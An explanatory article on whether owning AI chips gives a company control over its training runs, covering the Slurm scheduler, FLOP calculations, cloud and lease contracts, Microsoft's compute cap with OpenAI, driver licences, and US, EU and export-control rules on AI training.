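# Chip ownership and control of compute: whether owning AI chips gives a company the right to run any training job

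## What owning a chip gives you and what running a job needs

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Companies buy them by the thousand, install them in data centres and hold legal title to them. Title gives a company the freedom to use its chips by default, but contracts, the law and whoever operates the machines can each limit which training jobs it runs without taking the title away.

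### Chips, training runs and how to count them

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and other chips are still compared to it. It contains circuits called Tensor Cores, which Nvidia says multiply matrices and add up the products. A neural network's computation consists mostly of this operation, repeated an enormous number of times. A single arithmetic operation on a decimal number is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

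Training creates or changes a model. The program repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. Developers state the size of a training run in total floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total matters because more computing power ("compute") has generally produced better models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind the leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

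Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these on-paper figures. Cumulative world capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The Decoder also reported that this capacity had a power demand of more than 10 gigawatts.

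### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers and philosophers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, though everyday speech treats it as one relation between a person and a thing. The usual reference is Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, names ownership first among the subjects that made Honoré's international reputation. The essay separates the right to possess a thing from the rights to use it, manage it, take income from it, and sell it or use it up. It also lists a prohibition on harmful use, so even full ownership is limited on Honoré's account.

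The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, last revised January 2026) gives a shorter list for tangible things such as chips. On this list, title consists of a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others use it and a power to transfer it. The owner of a rack of H100s may therefore run programs on it, rent it out or sell it, and everyone else has a duty to leave it alone. The entry calls this set a default because the law sometimes omits or modifies one of the parts.

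A company can give up one of the rights that come with owning chips and still hold title to them. If it leases its chips to a customer for three years, it still owns them and collects the rent, but the customer decides what they compute during that time. A company that pledges its chips as security for a loan can keep using them, but if the company stops paying, the lender may take and sell them. A buyer who has promised the seller not to rent the chips out has given up that source of income but kept the other rights of ownership.

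Public rules can do the same. In the encyclopedia's example, the owner of a building in a historic district may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not knock it down to build a skyscraper. A rule that let a company run databases and old models on its chips but barred large new training runs would be similar. The building is still private property, but according to the entry, we would be more inclined to call the "owner" a steward of society's decisions if public agencies came to control too many other decisions about it. The entry gives no threshold for "too many", and there is probably no general one.

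Some theorists reject the view that ownership is a bundle of rights. They want to restore the everyday idea of a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and some of them think that dividing ownership into separate rights hides its importance for a free society. Those who keep the bundle mostly regard the right to exclude others as central, while another group puts more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how the thing is used. On either view, a company under a training ban still has title to its chips. If exclusion is central, the company also still owns them in a robust sense, since it can keep everybody else off them. But if agenda-setting is central, the ban restricts something close to the core of ownership, because there is not much to decide about a chip other than what it computes.

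### One job, from submission to finish

A legal right to use a chip does not by itself make the chip run. Suppose a company owns two servers with eight H100s in each and wants to train a model. An engineer logs in and writes a short script that states how many chips the job needs, for how long, and which program to start. The engineer then submits the script to a scheduler, the software that shares out chips and time among jobs. A common choice is Slurm, which is open source. According to SchedMD, the firm that develops Slurm, the submission command finishes as soon as Slurm's controller has the script and has given the job an ID number. The job itself may wait in a queue until enough chips are free. The user guide *Slurm Main Commands* labels a waiting job PENDING, a job that has its chips RUNNING, and a finished job COMPLETED or, if something went wrong, FAILED.

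By the time the job runs, firmware, which is code stored on the chip and its circuit board, has started and configured the hardware. The training program then passes its calculations to a driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. The 16 chips work on parts of the same model and have to exchange results constantly. Chips in the same server use Nvidia's own links, which Nvidia says run at 900 gigabytes per second for the H100, and chips in different servers use the data-centre network. At the end, the program writes the trained weights to a file on disk.

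Each of these steps depends on something that somebody is in a position to refuse.

| What the job needs | What it is for | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses the servers | The landlord or hosting company; a planning authority, before construction |
| Power | Runs the chips | The electricity supplier; the operator, who can switch off a rack |
| Cooling | Carries off heat, without which the chips slow down or stop | The operator |
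| Network | Brings in data and links the servers | The operator inside the building; the internet provider outside it |
| Firmware | Starts and configures the chip | The chip maker, which writes it |
| Driver | Hands work from the operating system to the chip | The chip maker, which licenses it; the administrator who installs it |
| Scheduler | Gives each job its chips and its time | The scheduler's administrator |
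| Login credentials | Let a user in | Whoever manages the accounts |

An electricity supplier cannot tell one job from another, and it can stop a training run only by stopping everything else in the building. The chip's maker can decline to issue new firmware or a new driver, but an H100 with its ordinary driver already installed does not need Nvidia's approval for each job.

The scheduler gives administrators much finer control, as SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes. Slurm keeps a record for each user, called an "association", that links a cluster, an account, a user name and, optionally, a particular group of machines. With enforcement on, a person without an association cannot run anything. Slurm rejects a job at submission if its requested time exceeds its limit. A job that would put its group over the permitted number of chips waits in the queue. A group can also have a limit on total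 chip-minutes, and when it reaches that limit, Slurm normally kills its running jobs and starts no new ones. If an administrator deletes an association, Slurm immediately cancels all of its running and waiting jobs, but lowering a limit does not affect running jobs.

Slurm does not enforce these account limits by default, so someone has to turn enforcement on. The limits are based on who requests resources and how much they request, so they apply equally to a language model job and a weather forecasting job of the same size.

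Nvidia bought SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, on 15 December 2025 and promises to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities*, 2025). The purchase gives Nvidia influence over Slurm's development but no veto over jobs, because each cluster's administrator sets the limits there.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent them from someone who does, and that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. The possessor may not be the legal owner. A company that places its own chips in another firm's building has legal title and a contract, but the other firm can disconnect them.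 If the host refuses a job, the owner can go to court, which will enforce a valid claim, but the job does not run in the meantime.

A company that owns its chips and also runs its own data centre is in a far stronger position, because it controls the scheduler, the accounts, the cooling and the internal network, and only a few suppliers are outside its control. An outside authority that wanted a say over the company's jobs would have to get it through a layer the company does not control, or require the company to give one up. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

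### How much training a set of chips can do

The amount of training that an owner can get out of its chips follows from a simple product:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For a training run, 50 percent is a realistic but optimistic figure.

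Nvidia's specification page lists a peak speed of 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) for the H100 at 8-bit precision, the format in which each number takes up eight binary digits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in a network. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's page on the chip, states that the values are half as large without sparsity. The peak for an ordinary dense calculation is therefore 1,979 teraFLOPS, the figure Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent.

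At 50 percent utilisation, then, one H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the company with 16 of them gets:

16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

To reach a total of 10^22 FLOP the chips need 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A total of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. (Both totals serve as thresholds in a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

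These times depend on the numerical precision and the number of chips. At 16-bit precision, the H100's dense speed halves and the two times become about 15 days and four years. At the original precision and the same utilisation, 1,000 H100s instead of 16 would complete 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the most computation a set of chips could have performed. Someone who knows only that a company had 16 H100s for one week can work out, without access to the program or the data, that it performed at most about 2 × 10^22 dense 8-bit operations, even at an impossible 100 percent utilisation. They cannot tell from this calculation whether the operations were used for training at all, or what kind of model resulted. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took fewer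 than 10^23 operations to train. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in about ten weeks.

### Why chips attract regulation when data and algorithms do not

Training requires data and algorithms as well as chips, but proposals to control AI development repeatedly focus on chips. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties of compute: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, a holder can deny others access to it, anyone can count it, and very few firms produce it.

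Large clusters of chips are much easier to detect, and therefore to govern, than small ones. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, before storage and cooling, and an estimate that only around 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Buildings of that kind need permits and a grid connection, and most are easy to identify on satellite images, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. On the same figures, the 16 chips owned by the company with two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which would be hard for a utility or a satellite to notice.

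Chips are also easy to withhold because they are physical objects, and while one user occupies a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Published data and algorithms can be copied widely within a day, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also a file that can be copied, and running one copy may take only a few dozen chips. This is a large part of the case for acting before or during a training run, because once the weights have spread, taking chips away from the company that trained the model does not retrieve it.

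Counting is the least controversial of the four. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, and the formula above gives the limit on training that follows from the count. A research team's talent has no comparable unit.

TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processor design above 90 percent. That figure dates from 2024 or earlier and excludes the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), whose chips account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. A rule that applies to a handful of companies can therefore cover most new chips before anyone takes ownership of them.

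None of this settles whether governments should use control of compute to regulate AI. Heim and colleagues favour this but warn that it can expose private and commercial information and concentrate power in whoever controls the compute. They would exempt small-scale computing. They also expect such control to become less effective, because better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching any given capability. But they argue that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute for as long as scaling improves performance, so watching a few large owners would still be useful. That seems right for the most capable models, but it does little about a dangerous model that needs only a modest cluster.

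Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Most data centres run other work alongside AI, and Sastry and colleagues note that outsiders would need the operator to monitor the jobs and report on them. Operators' own knowledge is also limited. Heim and colleagues say a cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The traffic can help the company tell training from serving a finished model, because serving customers produces constant traffic, while training mostly reads data from storage on the site.

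## Contracts and software licences that already bind chip owners

Companies get access to AI chips in four common ways. They can buy chips and run them in their own data centre, rent capacity from a cloud provider, put their own chips in another firm's building (colocation), or lease chips from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a firm that investors set up to own them. The company's own engineers start the jobs in every case, but someone else often owns the chips or has the power to stop a job.

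| Arrangement | Who has title | Who can start a job | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips, own data centre | The company | The company | The company |
| Cloud rental | The cloud provider, or a firm that leases chips to it | The customer, within the capacity it rents | The customer; the provider, by suspending the account |
| Own chips, another firm's building | The company | The company | The company; the host, by cutting off power, network or access |
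| Lease from an SPV | The SPV | The company that leases the chips | That company; the data centre's operator; the SPV after a default, by ending the lease and taking the chips back |

A colocation host usually has no account on its customer's scheduler, so it can't stop one job without stopping them all. Hosting contracts commonly allow it to do this when the customer does not pay. A cloud provider has finer control because it runs the software that allocates machines. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) typically owns the chips but, as long as the rent is paid, has no say over the jobs beyond what the lease gives it.

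Companies also combine these arrangements. SpaceX, which has acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, leases chips from an investment vehicle and rents capacity in its data centres to Anthropic and Google. A single chip can therefore be owned by one firm, operated by a second and used by a third.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so the best figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). Smaller AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, own much of the rest. Projects backed by governments outside the US made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025,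 but companies rather than governments appear to own most of those chips.

Epoch AI gets these numbers by dividing chip makers' sales among the buyers. Nvidia has attributed roughly half of its data-centre revenue to its largest cloud customers, without naming each one's share. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the buyers' reported spending on equipment. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's in-house chips to Amazon, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, begins selling them to outside customers.

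In this data, Epoch AI uses "ownership" to describe which companies control the compute, without applying a strict legal or financial test. It counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. When outside investors hold part of the title through an SPV or a joint venture, it may still count the chips as the technology company's, as it does for some of xAI's data centres. It counts chips pledged to a lender like any others. The figures are therefore a better guide to who runs the chips than to who could sell them.

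By this measure xAI was, before SpaceX acquired it, the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all of theirs, yet both are among the largest users. The median estimates for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI first among five leading developers, with the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic third with 1.19 million. (Google DeepMind may in fact have been ahead of OpenAI, as the ranges overlap.)

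Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought more chips, but so far mostly without owning them. In 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with the British start-up Fractile for an initial order of roughly $250 million of its chips, according to Bass (2026), in *Anthropic taps Google chip veteran Amir Salek*. That is about 0.2 percent of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPUs. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, takes the lease figure from a Reuters report on Anthropic's stock-market listing prospectus. OpenAI intends to buy TPUs from Google, with the final terms still unknown, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in late October 2026 as *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out*. OpenAI also plans to start using its own chip, Jalapeno, developed with Broadcom.

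### Leases, loans and what the financiers can demand

Anthropic leases TPUs because it could not easily finance a purchase. It has no credit rating, and banks would not lend it enough, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times. Google and Broadcom did not want the chips on their own balance sheets either. Morgan Stanley therefore helped set up a firm, Compute SPV, to buy about a million TPUs for $35 billion and lease them to Anthropic. Most of the money comes from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom covers about $30 billion of the purchase if Anthropic stops paying.

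xAI's arrangement is similar. De la Maza, in *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale*, describes a vehicle of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners that buys $5.4 billion of computing hardware, built around Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leases it to an xAI subsidiary. It is a triple-net lease, which means that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The tenant has nearly all the burdens of an owner, and the vehicle has the title. A larger $20 billion plan for xAI's Colossus 2 data centre was to be lease-to-own, according to *Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), so that xAI could end up with the title as well.

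The lenders in these deals set terms to protect their repayment. Loans against equipment usually come with covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep until the debt is repaid. The borrower typically agrees to insure the chips, keep them at a named site, not sell them or pledge them to anyone else, and maintain a minimum level of cash or earnings. None of these promises concerns the size of a training run. A lender has little reason to care whether a chip trains a language model or forecasts the weather, as long as the work is legal and makes money.

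If a borrower defaults, US commercial law lets the lender seize pledged chips without going to court first, as long as it does so peacefully. Loan contracts also tend to contain an acceleration clause, which makes the whole debt payable at once. Anthropic's prospectus warns that some payment or performance defaults could make much of its lease obligations due immediately, and that Anthropic could draw on Broadcom's loan of up to $42 billion only to a limited extent to cover them. According to Dina, Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

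The same prospectus discloses that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest", which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. The lease costs roughly $25 billion a year. A bill that large gives a company a strong incentive to use its chips for whatever brings in revenue, so the financing probably influences which jobs the company runs, even if no clause mentions them.

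### What a cloud provider can forbid or cut off

Cloud contracts deal with use more directly. They usually include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do, and a clause allowing the provider to suspend service. At Amazon Web Services, a typical case, the policy prohibits, among other things, illegal or fraudulent activity, encouraging violence and attacking other computer systems. The customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account on notice if the customer breaches the agreement, or if Amazon determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon makes this judgement itself, and a customer who disagrees has to dispute it while the account is suspended. Export rules can also require providers to check who their customers are.

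A training run does not breach a policy like Amazon's just because it is large. But the policy lets the provider stop a run that it knows about and believes is part of, for example, a hacking operation.

The biggest customers negotiate their own contracts, and most of the terms stay private. One exception is SpaceX's May 2026 agreement to give Anthropic access to roughly 325,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month (Fortune, 2026). Musk wrote on X that his company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the posts on his blog, remarked that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm. The condition was not in the press release, and according to Euronews (2026) nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract.

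SpaceX may not need such a clause, because a party that can cancel without giving a reason does not have to prove harm to humanity. Gizmodo reported that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could afterwards cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceWar, an industry news site that examined the filing for SpaceX's stock-market listing, gives a term that runs to May 2029, with the same 90 days' notice. SpaceX's contract with Google, for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, has a similar exit. Either party may leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

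Ninety days' notice gives a provider commercial leverage but is a poor way to prevent a particular training run. Even if the 325,000 chips each performed only as well as an H100 at 50 percent utilisation, they would complete about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in those 90 days. This is 2,500 times the higher of the two thresholds in the MIRI draft, so only a right to suspend immediately could stop a run in time.

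A customer with several providers is also harder for any one of them to stop. Anthropic says in its filing that it manages its computing capacity "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", and Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* lists four families of chips in that pool. If one provider withdrew, Anthropic would lose capacity but could continue with the others. An analyst quoted by Mint cautions that moving work between types of chip is difficult, and more so for training than for running finished models.

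### Microsoft's cap on the size of its own models

Microsoft, one of the largest chip owners in the world, provides the clearest case of a contract that limited what an owner could train. It invested billions of dollars in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and received rights to use OpenAI's technology. In return, it agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself, according to Fortune (2025). AGI is a loosely defined term for a system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The Decoder reported that the ban was to last until 2030.

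The agreement also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, with the cap defined as an amount of computation. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in March 2024 to lead the company's consumer AI unit, told Fortune that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

Microsoft had the hardware. The research firm Omdia estimated that it acquired 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024 alone, more than twice as many as Meta, the next-largest US buyer. If they were all H100s running at 50 percent utilisation, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 35 minutes, by the formula in the previous section. In practice they were spread over many sites and customers, so no single job could have used them all. Microsoft owned its chips, ran the data centres and controlled the schedulers. Its engineers could have started a larger run on any day,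 but Microsoft had promised another company that it would not.

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties" (Microsoft, 2025). A narrower limit replaced the old one. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI is declared, compute thresholds apply to the resulting models. OpenAI published the same wording and described the thresholds only as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Nine days later Suleyman announced a new group at Microsoft, the MAI Superintelligence Team.

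The revised limit now depends on whether a training run uses OpenAI's technology, as well as on how much computing Microsoft does. The contract could therefore allow one run and prohibit another of the same size on the same chips. Counting chips or measuring power would not reveal the difference. OpenAI would need to know what had gone into the model, and it would have to rely mainly on Microsoft for that information.

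Two sophisticated companies thought a compute cap definite enough to put in a contract, which counts against the objection that such limits are unworkable. The case is weaker evidence that contracts can make AI development safer, because the old cap protected OpenAI's commercial position and ended when both sides agreed to drop it. Third parties normally have no right to enforce such a contract or to object when the parties change it.

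### What a seller can enforce after the sale

Microsoft's cap came from a partner, but a chip maker might try to attach a limit to the chip itself, for example by selling it on condition that nobody uses it for training runs above a certain size. The maker would struggle to enforce that condition under US patent law because of the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*.

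Lexmark makes printers and holds patents on its toner cartridges. It sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them only once and not to pass the empty ones to anyone but Lexmark. Other companies, including Impression Products, acquired empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them for less. Lexmark sued for patent infringement, arguing that it had sold the cartridges with only limited rights. The Court held that once a patent holder sells an item, its patent rights in that item are exhausted, whatever restrictions it tried to impose and whether the sale takes place in the United States or abroad. The Court gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which would struggle to do business if every company that made a patented part could still control the part after selling it.

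The Court left open the possibility that Lexmark could enforce its customer agreements as contracts. Likewise, if a chip maker sells an H100 to a company that makes a written promise about training runs, it can sue the company for breaking that promise, but it cannot use its patents to stop the run.

Software is different because its makers usually license it instead of selling it. They keep ownership of the copy and let the user run it on stated terms. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court treated a customer as a licensee, not an owner, because the maker called the transaction a licence, significantly restricted transfer of the software and imposed notable restrictions on its use. A user who goes beyond the licence may infringe the copyright, since installing and running a program involves copying it. An AI chip cannot do much without the maker's driver, so a licence on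 the driver can restrict how the owner uses the chip.

Nvidia already uses its driver licence to restrict what owners can do with GeForce, its line of consumer graphics cards. GeForce cards can train neural networks and cost much less than Nvidia's data-centre products. Under the current licence, GeForce and Titan software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The same clause limits the software to GeForce or Titan hardware "you own". Read literally, this makes owning the hardware a condition of using the software, which would exclude a company that leases its cards. Another clause prohibits commercial hosting with the software except where the agreement expressly allows it.

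The data-centre restriction dates from late 2017. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a page by the cloud company Lambda, noted that the licence did not define a data centre and guessed that a small rack in an office server room would not count. Another version of the Nvidia GeForce licence makes an exception for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrencies rely on. That version allowed a company to process a blockchain on GeForce cards in a data centre, but not to train a model on them there. A company that owns a warehouse full of GeForce cards may sell them to anyone, but it lacks permission to run them there with Nvidia's driver.

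The clause does not cover chips such as the H100, which Nvidia sells for data centres. Nvidia's motive was presumably commercial, since the restriction steers corporate buyers towards more expensive products. But a chip maker could use a similar clause to restrict large training runs, either by choice or because a government required it. It would then have to find out who was breaking the licence. Nvidia has sometimes used software to enforce its licences. In an older version of its virtual GPU software, which shares chips among several users, performance degraded over time if a machine failed to obtain a licence.

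### What happens after a breach

A company that breaks a contract normally owes damages, a sum meant to put the other party where it would have been if the company had kept its promise. That sum is easy to work out for an unpaid lease but not for a training run above an agreed limit, because the other party would have to show how much the extra computation had cost it. A contract can fix the amount in advance, but US courts refuse to enforce an amount that works as a penalty. A company that expects a model to earn more than the damages may decide to break the contract and pay them.

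Courts can also issue an injunction ordering the company to stop. They grant one for breach of contract mainly where money would not be an adequate remedy, and the claimant has to learn of the training run while it is still under way. The fastest remedies do not require a court. A cloud provider can suspend the account, a host can switch off the racks, and a supplier can refuse the next delivery. OpenAI could not cut off the chips that Microsoft ran for itself in any of these ways.

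Nvidia's GeForce licence with the blockchain exception ends automatically if the customer breaches it, and the customer must then destroy all copies of the software. If the customer went on using it, Nvidia could sue for copyright infringement, but would not be certain to win. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court that decided *Vernor* distinguished terms that limit the scope of a licence from ordinary promises about behaviour, and held that breaking such a promise is only a breach of contract. The words "not licensed for datacenter deployment" look like a limit on scope, which favours Nvidia, but a court would still have to find that the forbidden use infringed a right that copyright protects.

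All these claims become weaker when the chips change hands. A contract binds the parties who agreed to it, so if a company promises not to train models above some size and then sells its chips, the buyer has promised nothing. Courts have long been reluctant to let restrictions follow movable goods to new owners, partly because buyers have no practical way to discover them, whereas land buyers can look up many restrictions in public records. A chip seller can require its customer to impose the same terms on the next buyer, and so on, but this stops working once any owner leaves them out. The seller may then have a claim against that owner, but usually not against whoever now has the chips.

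Financiers have better protection because they have rights in the chips themselves. A company that leases chips from an SPV does not own them, so if it sells them, the SPV can generally reclaim them from the buyer. A lender that has registered its security interest can usually reclaim chips that the borrower sells without permission. These rights protect the financiers' money but do not bind a buyer to any promise the seller made about training.

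Nvidia's driver licence also binds later owners of its GeForce cards. Someone who buys a used one has no contract with Nvidia about the card, but needs a driver to use it and accepts Nvidia's terms by installing one. The data-centre restriction therefore applies to each new owner directly and doesn't depend on any promise by the previous owner.

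## Government rules on what owned chips may be used for

Government rules can bind people who never dealt with the chip's seller, because the rules do not depend on a promise by the owner. Export controls apply to the chip itself, and they still apply after it leaves the United States, however often it is resold. They also apply to the user, mainly based on the country where a company or its parent has its headquarters. AI safety laws apply to the model, imposing duties once a training run passes a certain size or the developer releases the model.

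These rules apply to different owners. A US company that trains a very large model on its own chips in Texas may have duties under California's AI law, but it needs no export licence. A Malaysian data centre now needs a US licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese firm, and has no duties under the Californian law.

### Training at home in the United States

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws requires a US company to get permission before starting a training run on its own chips in the United States. They require developers to publish plans, assess risks and report certain events.

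Federal law now contains no general duty even to report a training run. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large new clusters, but they did not have to wait for an answer before starting. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess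 and reduce catastrophic risks.

SB 53 could still make a training run illegal, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the developer promised in its framework to halt training at some level of danger until new safeguards were ready, continuing the run would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

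New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it resembles California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must also register with the state, but registration does not require an official to approve any particular training run.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a US company only if it puts such a model on the European market, wherever the training took place. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine the developer and order it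 to withdraw the model from the European market, but it has no power to approve or refuse a training run in the United States.

Most chip owners will never reach these thresholds. At the speeds in the first section, 16 H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations and 200 years to perform 10^26. The 325,000 chips in SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic would pass 10^26 operations in less than four days, even if each were only as fast as an H100.

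The leading federal bills on model safety would not require a permit for training either. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The outline would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is stricter and would forbid developers to deploy models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme. That condition applies to release, so a company could still train the model first.

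Export law places one narrow restriction on AI training within the United States. US companies and citizens need a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, and the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that training an AI model for them can count as support. The restriction depends on who the model is for and applies to training runs of any size.

### How export controls follow a chip and its user

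The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that such a chip remains under the regulations after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

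BIS measures a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Measuring at 16 bits gives the same result, because the speed halves while the bit length doubles.

Since October 2023 the regulations have also required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rest of this section calls such an entity a restricted company. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring,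 June 2026) reported that BIS had confirmed that this requirement applies worldwide. It therefore still applies when a Chinese company buys H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The industry believed the company could still rent the chips there. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

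### The 2024 proposal and the January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department tried to regulate the rental of computing power in January 2024. It proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model suitable for malicious cyber activity. The department could then have restricted or banned accounts for particular customers or countries. The proposal would not have restricted US companies from training on their own chips.

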